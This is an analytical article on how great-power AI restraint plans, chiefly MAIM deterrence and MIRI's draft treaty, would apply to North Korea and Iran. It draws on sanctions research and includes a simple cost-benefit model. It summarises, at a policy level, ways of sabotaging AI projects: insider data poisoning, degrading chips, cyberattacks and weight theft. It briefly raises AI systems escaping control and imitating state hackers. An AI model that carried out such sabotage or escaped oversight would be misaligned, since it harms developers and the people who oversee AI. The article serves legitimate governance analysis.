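# Isolated states and AI agreements built for great powers: the cases of North Korea and Iran

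## North Korea, Iran and the problem of governing states that are already punished

Isolated states are countries under broad sanctions that have little trade, finance or diplomacy left for other governments to cut off. North Korea is the clearest present case and Iran a partial one. North Korea has nuclear weapons, Iran has enriched uranium for years while denying that it wants nuclear weapons, and both governments employ hackers against foreign targets. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), the two come up mainly as a gap in plans designed for other countries. Most proposals for restraining dangerous AI concern the United States and China, which build the most capable systems, and depend on each having a great deal to lose if the other retaliates. Such proposals may not work on a government that has already lost most of what retaliation could take away.

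### Deterrence, arms control and nonproliferation

Deterrence means persuading a government not to act by changing what it expects to follow. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept enough missiles on submarines to destroy the other's cities after taking a first strike. Deterrence by denial lowers the chance that the act will succeed. The United States keeps interceptor missiles in Alaska so that North Korea cannot count on a small nuclear attack getting through.

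Economic sanctions are mostly a form of punishment, so a threat to cut off trade has force only while there is trade to cut off, and a penalty already in place deters nothing further. The governments that imposed it can still bargain by offering to lift it, but this works only if the target believes the offer. Denial does not depend on the target's wealth. An embargo on computer chips, if it holds, restricts a poor state with one ally as much as a rich state with many.

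Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, use "arms control" for any agreement between states to control the development, production or use of weapons, including nonproliferation agreements. For isolated states it helps to separate the two, because they involve different bargains. Arms control in the narrower sense is a set of mutual limits among states that already have a weapon or could soon have it. The New START treaty, which capped American and Russian long-range warheads, was an example until it expired in February 2026 without a replacement, as Kristensen and Korda note in *World nuclear forces* (2026). Nonproliferation keeps a weapon or its ingredients from those who do not have it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bars all but five of its members from building nuclear weapons and obliges the rest to accept safeguards, which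 are inspection and accounting of nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Under arms control, each party gives something up and can take it back if the other cheats. Nonproliferation is lopsided because a few states keep the weapon while the others go without it in return for civil nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. A government that gets little in return has less reason to stay in the agreement.

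Lamberth and Scharre argue that states keep to arms control chiefly because they fear retaliation in kind, and that a treaty's legal standing matters little. They draw on work by the political scientist James Morrow, who studied breaches of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that a violation by one side almost always led to one by the other. In their best-known example, Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities for fear that Britain would bomb German ones, but this restraint collapsed after German crews hit central London by mistake in August 1940.

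The case gives reasons both to expect and to doubt that North Korea and Iran can be deterred. Britain and Germany were already at war and had no commerce left between them to protect, yet fear of retaliation still restrained them for a while. So a state that has lost its trade can still be deterred, because it still has cities, an army and leaders who want to stay alive. But Hitler feared retaliation in kind, and an attack on AI data centres cannot be answered in kind against a state that has none.

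### How isolated the two states are

| | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded trade | About $3.1 billion in 2025 | About $110 billion in the year to March 2026, leaving out oil exports |
| Main partner | China, 98.2% of trade | China, more than a quarter of trade in 2024 |
| Sanctions in force | UN sanctions since 2006, much tightened in 2016–17; US, EU, Japanese and South Korean sanctions as well | US sanctions and a US naval blockade; UN sanctions whose revival in 2025 Russia and China reject |
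| Nuclear and NPT status | Nuclear-armed; announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 | No known weapon; still an NPT member, with inspectors shut out of the sites bombed in 2025 |
| Internet exposure | A small vetted group reaches the global internet; others see at most a domestic network | Most people were online before the 2026 war; the state filters heavily and has cut outside connections in crises |
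| Known AI computing resources | No public evidence of a large AI cluster | No public evidence of a large AI cluster; universities run modest supercomputers |

The North Korean trade figures come from KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, as reported in The Korea Times' *N. Korea's exports hit 8-year high in 2025* (2026). The Iranian total comes from customs data in Financial Tribune's *Iran Posts $110 Billion in Trade in 2025–26*. Iran has roughly 90 million people and North Korea about 26 million, so recorded trade per head is about $1,200 in Iran and $120 in North Korea. Neither country's figure includes smuggling or stolen money, which may be a serious omission for North Korea.

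North Korea exported $469 million of goods in 2025, its highest total in eight years but only about a quarter of the $1.77 billion it exported in 2017. Almost all its remaining trade is with China, which has been buying more. Trade between the two countries reached $325.8 million in April 2026, the highest since the UN imposed sweeping sanctions nearly a decade earlier, Ji reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Western governments that threaten North Korea with harsher sanctions are therefore, in practice, asking China to restrict that trade.

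Iran has many more trade partners and so still has something to lose, and it was losing some of them during 2026. AFP's *Iran's main trade partners at risk from Trump's 'economic warfare'* (2026) lists China, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, Iraq, Russia and, on a smaller scale, Germany and Japan. The Emirates supplied 30.6 per cent of Iran's imports in 2024, more than China did, but announced in August 2026 that they were suspending all trade. Under the American blockade, Iran has moved cargo to its land borders and the Caspian Sea. Press TV's *Iran cuts foreign trade decline to 20%, clears border queues despite blockade* (2026) gives the government's account, in which trade is down by only a fifth. Press TV is Iranian state television and has reason to play down the damage, but even the economy minister presented inflation of just under 100 per cent as good news.

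Iran had far more to lose before 2018. According to a United Nations summary of a Security Council meeting, Iran accepted limits and monitoring under the 2015 nuclear deal in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. By AFP's figures, India's trade with Iran fell from $17 billion in the financial year 2018–19 to $1.7 billion in 2024–25. Indian companies had to consider their ties to American customers and banks.

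Much of the Chinese trade that survived has no such exposure. According to Reuters' *Factbox-Trump threatens to isolate Iran. Who are its trading partners?* (2026), China has spent the past decade building up a ring-fenced group of refiners that process mainly Iranian oil and do little business with the United States. Traders relabel the oil as Malaysian or Indonesian and settle in Chinese currency. Each round of sanctions drives off the partners most vulnerable to pressure and leaves the trade best able to withstand the next round. That is a reason to expect diminishing returns from further sanctions, even against a state like Iran that still trades a good deal.

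Governments disagree about whether UN sanctions on Iran are in force. The 2015 deal contained a "snapback", a procedure for restoring the old UN sanctions without a new vote, and Britain, France and Germany invoked it in 2025. According to Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026), the three European countries hold that the sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, while Russia, China and Iran hold that the move was legally void and that the whole UN framework lapsed three weeks later. Because of this dispute, the committee that should oversee the sanctions had no chair and no panel of experts in September 2026, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

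The nuclear row of the table does not show that the two states differ in bargaining position. North Korea has no treaty membership left to bargain with. Kristensen and Korda count it among nine nuclear-armed states. The IAEA has had no inspectors there since 2009 and follows the programme by satellite. AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports another extension to the enrichment plant at Yongbyon, and CNA's *North Korea says its nuclear status is ‘irreversible’* (2026) reports that Pyongyang calls its nuclear status "irreversible".

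Iran belongs to the NPT and can threaten to leave it, which is one more way in which it is less isolated than North Korea. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that Tehran has not accounted for its highly enriched uranium since American and Israeli strikes in June 2025, and that the agency's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran says talks on monitoring cannot go ahead under threat of attack, though it restates a "firm commitment to resume" safeguards when conditions allow, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, made leaving the treaty depend on American behaviour. Euronews' *Iran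 MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of parliament were debating an exit in mid-November. On 23 November, Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026), a Russian item drawn from the Iranian press, reported that the head of parliament's national security committee had promised a quick law once the leadership decides.

The last two rows concern each country's exposure to retaliation in kind. A country with few connected computers has few targets for enemy hackers, and one without AI clusters has none for an enemy to sabotage. North Korea is less exposed than Iran on both counts. However, the evidence on computing is thin, and a lack of public signs of AI clusters is weaker evidence in a country as closed as North Korea than it would be almost anywhere else.

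### "Rogue", "pariah" and "isolated"

American officials made "rogue state" a common phrase in the 1990s, for a short list that usually included North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya. The State Department replaced it with "states of concern" in June 2000, and the next administration brought it back. "Pariah state" is a similar term, which Lamberth and Scharre use for the governments that have occasionally resorted to chemical weapons. Both terms come from these states' opponents, and neither Pyongyang nor Tehran accepts them.

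The label "rogue" has some justification, because it refers to conduct, and North Korea did join the NPT, leave it and then build a bomb. But conduct does not settle who gets the label. India, Israel and Pakistan are all on Kristensen and Korda's list and never joined the NPT, yet Washington seldom calls them rogue. Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, accused the IAEA of double standards in September 2026 after it criticised her country's weapons, and one can see her point without sympathising with her. A defender of the label can answer that breaking a promise is worse than never making one. The label also implies that such a government is too reckless to deter, which needs evidence from its past behaviour.

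Other states' policies are part of what isolates North Korea and Iran. In 2018, American sanctions made Iranian oil too costly for Indian refiners that still wanted it. But the word "isolated" can mislead if it suggests that these governments had no part in their isolation. The UN imposed its sanctions on North Korea in response to nuclear tests. North Korea also closed its own borders against Covid-19 in 2020, which reduced its trade that year more than any sanction did, and the first passenger train from there to China in six years ran only in March 2026.

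### What an AI agreement would have to reach

An agreement does not need to include every state. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that limits are easier to reach when fewer countries have to take part, and cites the Cold War as the model, when two superpowers could settle most things between them. It also quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who points out that a ban can hardly count as successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay outside it. Whether an AI agreement has to include North Korea and Iran therefore depends on whether they could make or use what it forbids, and making AI is very different from using it.

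Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI model, measured in operations (FLOP). In training, a developer adjusts the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of internal numbers also known as weights, using an enormous quantity of text and exercises. Training the largest models takes 10^26 operations or more. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would need over 3,000 years to do that, while 20,000 such chips would finish in about two months. Running the finished model takes far less compute. Producing one fragment of a word takes very roughly two operations per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10^15 operations to write a thousand-fragment answer. The same chip could do that many operations in two seconds, though it takes several chips together to hold the model in memory. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters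 anyone can download and run. Whoever downloads it does not have to train it, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

Inspectors who count chips might well notice an isolated state assembling 20,000 of them, but they would be very unlikely to notice a few servers running a downloaded model. Lamberth and Scharre think AI is too widespread for containment to succeed. They mean AI in general, including its everyday military uses, and their argument is much stronger for running models than for training the largest ones.

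No treaty limiting advanced AI exists as of December 2026. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit what anyone may build. Many proposals would set such limits, and most start from a bargain between the United States and China. North Korea and Iran have not yet been subject to an AI limit, so the evidence on how they would treat one has to come from their conduct over nuclear weapons and hacking.

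## How AI restraint between great powers is meant to work

Two plans for restraining advanced AI are detailed enough to show how they would affect a state like North Korea. One relies on threats of sabotage and can begin without a treaty. The other is a complete draft treaty of fifteen articles, one of which permits military strikes. Both centre on the United States and China and aim to stop a rush to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

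### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the sabotage plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Their argument starts from what a government would fear if a rival raced ahead. The rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and use the AI to invent weapons faster than anyone else could. If it learned to find nuclear submarines or shoot down a retaliatory missile strike, for example, nuclear deterrence would fail. Either outcome threatens the other state's survival, so its government has reason to act before the rival's project finishes. Their greatest worry is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out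 AI research without people. Their example is 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and a short lead could become a lasting one.

States can respond to a rival's AI project in escalating steps, starting with espionage, such as breaking into a company's internal messages or its engineers' phones. Next comes covert sabotage. For example, a blackmailed insider might corrupt the training data, or hackers might make the chips fail slightly more often, so that the finished model performs worse than expected and no one is sure why. The later steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that missile strikes would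 be necessary.

A government could try to protect its project by building it underground. By one estimate, this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. Each side therefore has to assume that its project is exposed. The hope is that neither makes the attempt.

Several measures are supposed to keep this standoff from turning into a war. Governments would tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular acts. They would build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. They would agree not to fortify the data centres, following the 1972 treaty in which Washington and Moscow limited their missile defences and so stayed vulnerable to each other. They would also accept inspections, so that a rival could tell a dangerous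 training run from an ordinary chatbot service and leave the chatbot alone.

The remaining measure, a crackdown on chip smuggling, is aimed at actors other than the great powers. According to the paper, agreement on the escalation ladder deters little if "rogue regimes" acquire large numbers of AI chips. Like nuclear deterrence, MAIM requires that destabilizing AI be "restricted to rational actors".

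*Superintelligence Strategy* leaves isolated states out of its deterrence scheme. It groups "small pariah states" with terrorists as "rogue actors". Deterrence works on the intentions of superpowers, but the paper considers rogue actors less predictable and so proposes to limit what they can do. Exporters would need a licence naming the recipient of each chip, and officials would visit to check that the chips were still there. The chips could also estimate their location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country. AI companies would guard their model weights against theft and build models that detect and refuse dangerous requests.

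MAIM threatens a superpower with the failure of a project it has started, while a pariah state is meant to be kept from starting one. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives little evidence for this distinction. Its discussion of rogue actors is mostly about terrorists. It says that the NPT united powers to keep nuclear material from terrorists, but the treaty is a bargain between governments. The paper mentions North Korea, which has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, as an example an escaped AI might copy. That is an odd illustration of unpredictability, since stealing foreign currency is fairly predictable for a government under sanctions. Iran appears as the target of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged its uranium centrifuges, and it is unclear whether a country of Iran's size counts as a "small" pariah.

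### A treaty with an enforcement clause

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt to AI development because they expect governments to cheat without verification and the threat of force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that includes both and proposes a halt that could last for decades. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley whose staff expect superintelligence, if built soon, to end in human extinction.

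An Executive Council would run the agreement, initially with two members, the United States and China. The Council would act only when both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that sets the detailed rules. Other countries, including small states, could join and suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore their suggestions and amend the treaty without their consent.

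The central limits apply to the computing used in training. The last column of the table shows how long a run at that scale would take on 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Computing used in training | Rule for members | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed | Up to a week |
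| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve; only listed methods | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Over two years |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model older than the treaty | Banned | Over ten weeks |

Members could keep no more than sixteen chips unmonitored, and would have 120 days to move any larger cluster into a declared site under inspection. The chip limit and the ban support each other, since nobody could reach the banned level on an unmonitored cluster in much less than two years.

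The ban is strict for its time. It would have outlawed the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. But Scher and colleagues concede that it is not feasible to stop people running models already released openly. They count between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 line by mid-2025, and the number grows every month without a treaty. They accept this because the models of August 2025 did not seem to them capable enough for running them to bring superintelligence much closer.

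States that stay out, known as non-parties, face an embargo. Only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Requests from non-parties for AI chips, or for the machines that make them, face a presumption of denial, and even ordinary advanced chips require authorisation and tracking. A non-party could still rent computing power from a data centre in a member state, monitored by inspectors, though under the proposal members could close this route too.

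Article XII lets any member act when it has credible evidence that a government or other actor, inside the treaty or outside it, is developing superintelligence in breach of the limits or is about to. Except in an emergency, the member should first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then take Protective Actions (cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, or military strikes on AI hardware). These must be necessary and proportionate, and must spare civilians where practical. The member may not annex territory or use the operation to change the regime. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and must stop once the threat has gone. Other members promise not to treat the operation as aggression, and the Council reviews it afterwards.

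The gentler steps would do little against North Korea, because trade restrictions, asset freezes and travel bans are already in force against it. The remaining steps are the Security Council, where Pyongyang has protectors, and then force. The safeguards are also weaker for outsiders. Because Council decisions need both members' consent, a finding against an American strike would apparently need Washington's vote. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, as treaties generally do, so a non-party that lost a data centre would remain free to call the strike an act of war and retaliate. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not obviously one.

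Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the sanctions, sabotage and air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Their rules for withdrawal draw on the case of North Korea. A departing member must give twelve months' notice, hand over or disable its large clusters before it leaves, and remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. They acknowledge that UN sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the NPT. The NPT is generally credited with keeping the number of nuclear states low, even though four countries got the bomb outside it. Scher and colleagues' agreement would have to prevent every such exception, because they regard a single superintelligence built outside it as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

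### The case for containment

Neither plan requires North Korea to agree to it, or even to be deterred. If a government cannot get the means to build advanced AI, it matters little whether its leaders are rational or how much trade they have left to lose.

Only a few companies supply the hardware for advanced AI. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them. Most of these processors are made with a process that probably only two or three factories can run. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines those factories depend on, and two or three companies dominate the supply of specialised memory. A country cannot copy this supply chain in secret. Even China, which has far greater resources than North Korea or Iran, has only an emerging supply chain of its own.

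A large cluster is also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues estimate that intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre of around 10,000 H100s from its size, power supply and heat. They are unsure about one of 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Frontier training takes at least thousands of chips. North Korea and Iran apparently have no large cluster, so to reach that scale they would have to pass through the whole range of sizes at which detection is likely.

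An agreement between the United States and China would close the largest gap in existing controls. American export rules on chips are aimed largely at China, which has strong reasons to evade them. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into the country. Under a joint ban, China would have its own reason to police the chip trade, and almost all of North Korea's recorded trade is with China. China might not use that leverage, but no other government has as much. If the two powers were alarmed enough to halt their own AI companies, they would be unlikely to tolerate a North Korean project. Scher and colleagues expect such a coalition to win over nearly every country by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions available if needed, and to suppress any remaining development.

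An AI agreement between great powers would have to deal with harder cases before North Korea or Iran. By one estimate, an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and an American-Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would last a couple of years before the next developer did. That developer would almost certainly come from a richer country than either. Controls strict enough to hold back a wealthy state with its own AI companies ought to be more than enough for a poor one with none.

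This argument is strong for building superintelligence from scratch, which takes resources far beyond either state's, but it weakens with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 10^22 in a little over four years, which sixteen chips could do in a week. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods. The ban would not bind a non-party's researchers, but they would be working without help from the rest of the field.

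### Where hold-outs cause trouble

Deterrence also depends on what the other side believes. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list what made nuclear deterrence hold, including an unmistakable trigger, missiles that both sides could see coming, and a shared understanding of what would follow, and find most of this missing from MAIM. AI improves gradually, so no single step clearly calls for sabotage. A government that doubts AI will bring dominance also has little reason to expect an attack over it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly argue in *Against racing to AGI* that states have an incentive for preventive war if they think AI would let its owner overpower everyone else.

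Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM relies on preemption, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and so does not need the conditions for nuclear retaliation. Red lines can start out vague and become clearer through dialogue. This answer is reasonable for Washington and Beijing, whose analysts study each other's AI closely, but weaker for Pyongyang, which has little part in such dialogue. The objection counts against MAIM as a way of dissuading an isolated government from trying, but much less as a way of stopping the attempt, because a missile destroys a data centre whatever the data centre's owner believes about AI.

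In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that sabotaging an AI project would probably only delay it, and notes that even Stuxnet likely affected just 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. A determined government might accept the delay, and the state trying to deter it would then have to threaten wider punishment. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips. That would suit the case of isolated states, because a chip factory is far easier to see than a dangerous capability.

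Abecassis does not discuss sabotage by a third country. By Hendrycks and colleagues' account, a project is at risk if any rival finds it unacceptable, and a state without data centres can attack those of others without fearing the same in return. Hendrycks and Khoja touch on this problem when they suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's AI. They also maintain that MAIM works whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. That may be true for the project's owner, who loses the project either way. But if North Korean hackers wrecked an American training run and Washington blamed Beijing, the two superpowers could begin to escalate over an attack neither had carried out.

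Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that MAIM makes conflicting demands on AI companies' security, which would have to be strong enough to keep models from non-state groups yet weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. North Korea fits neither group, because MAIM is meant to keep model weights out of its hands but it has a government's hackers. A company that Chinese intelligence can enter may well be one that North Korean intelligence can enter too, and with a stolen model North Korea would not need the chips or the training run on which containment depends.

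Work from 2026 raises doubts about the alliances behind both plans. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a restraint regime in which the United States and China each bring in their allies, and warns that it would break down if fewer states clearly sided with either. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) forecasts that AI will make great powers' backing of smaller states in wars cheaper and easier to deny. If so, patrons will have more reason to arm their clients than to discipline them. Both predictions could prove wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether states would accept the monitoring that a ban requires, citing the obstacles that have long held up international control of atomic energy. The MIRI draft would require a member to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, which is a great deal to ask of a government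 as closed as North Korea's.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that NATO's members and China sign an agreement while some weaker states stay out, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. Compliance then depends mainly on reputation, which matters most to countries that expect to keep trading. Reputation would give a state with little trade little reason to comply.

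Finke also recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, compared with MIRI's twelve. The shorter period is based on a scenario in which a lagging non-signatory obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so signatories would need to be free of the limits by then to stay ahead. The notice periods differ because Scher and colleagues expect that members could foresee or prevent an outsider's build-up, while Finke plans for the case in which they cannot. In that case a single hold-out could cause the limits to collapse without attacking anyone. It would need the money and electricity for a very large data centre, so a richer country is more likely to do this than North Korea or Iran.

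## Three views of what restrains an isolated government

The chip embargo in both plans would probably cause a North Korean AI project to fail, whatever the country's leaders wanted. The accompanying trade restrictions and threats of retaliation work only on a government that weighs what it might lose. Scholars disagree about whether isolated governments weigh such losses and, if so, which ones.

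### When breaking an agreement pays

Suppose that a government which keeps to an agreement enjoys benefits worth A, such as trade, aid or the other members' restraint. If it breaks the agreement, it has a probability q of gaining something worth G, such as a working weapon. Other governments have a probability p of catching it, and if they do, it loses A and suffers a further loss L, which could be anything from a frozen bank account to an air strike. Complying is worth A. Cheating is worth, on average, A − p × (A + L) + q × G. So the government does better to comply when

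p × (A + L) > q × G

The left side is the expected cost of cheating and the right side is the expected gain.

The model is crude because it assumes that leaders care only about averages, that a violation can benefit the violator even after discovery, and that trade, weapons and air strikes can be measured on one scale. But it shows which term each policy changes. Inspections raise p, threats raise L, offers raise A, and embargoes lower q. Outsiders have the least influence over G, and a large G can outweigh all the other terms. Lamberth and Scharre note that nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet governments have had much more success in banning chemical weapons. They attribute this to the greater usefulness of nuclear weapons, and conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable.

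The table uses invented numbers, chosen only to show how the terms interact.

| Invented case | p | A | L | q | G | Expected cost of cheating | Expected gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great power | 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 0.6 | 70 | 50 | 42 | Complies |
| Isolated state, tight embargo | 0.5 | 0 | 15 | 0.1 | 70 | 7.5 | 7 | Barely complies |
| Isolated state, leaky embargo | 0.5 | 0 | 15 | 0.2 | 70 | 7.5 | 14 | Cheats |
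| Leaky embargo, plus an offer worth 20 | 0.5 | 20 | 15 | 0.2 | 70 | 17.5 | 14 | Complies |
| Same offer, believed at half its value | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 0.2 | 70 | 12.5 | 14 | Cheats |

A state has little to lose when A + L is small. With these numbers, the great power complies until its chance of success passes 71 per cent, while the isolated state stops complying at 11 per cent. An embargo would therefore have to be much tighter to restrain the isolated state. Better inspections would hardly help, because even a certain penalty is small. With the leaky embargo, other governments would need a 93 per cent chance of catching the isolated state cheating to deter it. The offer of 20 works only if the leaders value it at more than 13, or about two-thirds of its face value.

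A includes only benefits that depend on good behaviour. If China would keep trading with North Korea after a violation, that trade does not restrain Pyongyang. A can therefore be zero for a country that still trades, and China could raise it for North Korea by making existing trade conditional on compliance.

### Nothing left to take

The most pessimistic view is that isolated governments cannot be deterred. The Bush administration took this position in its 2002 National Security Strategy. It expected threats of retaliation to work less well on the leaders of rogue states, whom it described as "gambling with the lives of their people, and the wealth of their nations". Two separate claims support this view. One is that there are no penalties left to threaten, which could be true even if the ruler is perfectly calculating. The other is that the rulers are unusually willing to take risks.

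The political scientist Joseph Nye used "entanglement" to mean ties that make an attack harm the attacker even if nobody retaliates. In 2009, for example, officers in China's army wanted Beijing to sell some of its large dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. The central bank objected that this would cost China dearly, and the government sided with the bank. North Korea has few such ties. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2019) accepts that entanglement "probably has little effect" on it and places more hope in "persistent engagement", the American doctrine of entering adversaries' networks to disrupt attacks and make them more expensive. This amounts to giving up on A and trying to change q and L.

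The claim about gambling can draw on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They asked people to choose between a certain gain of 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000, and 80 per cent took the certain gain. When the gains became losses, 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent risk of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble was worse on average. By analogy, a ruler who compares the present with a better past may take a gamble that is worse on average to recover what sanctions took away.

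Prospect theory's prediction depends on what the ruler compares the present with. A ruler who compares it with exile or death does not see it as a loss, so the theory predicts caution, like that of the people who took the certain 3,000. Nobody can observe Kim Jong Un's point of comparison. Unless analysts fix it in advance, they can use the theory to explain a reckless decision and a careful one equally well. Results from questionnaires about modest sums also may not carry over to decisions about war.

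The record of other countries is another reason for doubt. A Hoover Institution essay, written before Iran and the great powers concluded their 2015 deal, describes North Korea as a garrison state that "behaves like a pirate" and accepts isolation in exchange for the bomb. But the same essay lists violations by well-connected states. Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union evaded naval limits in the 1930s, and the Soviet Union broke or probably broke several weapons agreements in the 1970s and 1980s. These governments had plenty to lose, but under the condition, a state with a large A will still cheat if it thinks p is low enough. A history of broken promises is therefore poor evidence that a government is indifferent to punishment.

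### Sanctions that work as threats

The strongest research on whether penalties run out concerns nuclear weapons. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) examines why sanctions seem to fail so often. It combines a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan, two American allies that had started nuclear weapons programmes.

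Nicholas Miller of Brown University argues that the threat of sanctions deters states before they start a weapons programme. A leader who expects sanctions, and whose country depends on the United States, decides against a programme, so no sanctions follow and the success goes unrecorded. The leaders who go ahead mostly depend little on Washington or want the bomb very badly, so the sanctions that are imposed fall on those least likely to give in. The threat became believable only in the late 1970s, after Congress passed laws requiring penalties. Since then, Miller finds, only "insulated, inward-looking regimes" have pursued nuclear weapons. He counts nearly a dozen states that started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple since.

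Miller extended the work in a book, *Stopping the Bomb*, which four scholars reviewed in Saunders, Coe and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-9* (2019). One reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, reports that sanctions succeeded in only three of the 22 cases where a programme was already under way. He compares them to speeding fines, which work mainly by deterring people from speeding at all. Sanctions can still stop an existing programme when the state did not expect them. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before the sanctions laws of the 1970s, so they had not allowed for the penalty. Iraq, and for a time Iran, met broader international sanctions than they had expected. In *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller likewise concludes from Taiwan and Pakistan that a threat can halt a programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk.

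For North Korea this is discouraging. The large successes came from states that depended heavily on the United States, and Miller measures dependence by trade, aid and American troops in the country, of which North Korea has essentially none. New sanctions are also unlikely to surprise its leaders, who have lived with them for decades. Iran is less clear, because unexpectedly broad sanctions did move it once. As far as anyone knows, neither country has begun a large AI training project. Threats have worked best at this stage, but they worked because the threatened states were dependent on the United States, and North Korea and Iran are not.

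The other reviewers question how much of the credit belongs to sanctions. Julia Macdonald notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries restrict sales of nuclear technology, dates from the same decade, which makes the two effects hard to separate. She also finds that Miller mostly infers leaders' reasons from what they did. Miller concedes that more evidence from inside the governments would help. He replies that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a programme since the late 1970s, while several others have, and that export controls should have affected both groups. This is a fair answer to the idea that controls did everything, but they may still have made threats more effective, by lowering q while the threat raised the cost.

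Andrew Coe's objection is more useful for thinking about isolated states. He argues that the United States could keep other countries from getting the bomb only because the Soviet Union was doing the same. If Washington had let its friends have the bomb, Moscow would have done likewise, and both would have lost influence over their friends. Miller disputes parts of this history, particularly the claim that the French bomb pushed the United States towards a general policy. But if Coe is right about the need for cooperation, restraining a country outside America's reach depends on whether it relies on another state that also wants to stop the spread of the bomb. For North Korea, that state would have to be China.

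### Rulers with their lives to lose

Other scholars agree that trade sanctions can take little more from these governments, but argue that their rulers can still be deterred. Dictators under sanctions still have power, families and their own lives to lose, and may guard them more closely because they have few other assets. In the condition, A is small, but L can be enormous if the act is serious enough to bring about the regime's destruction.

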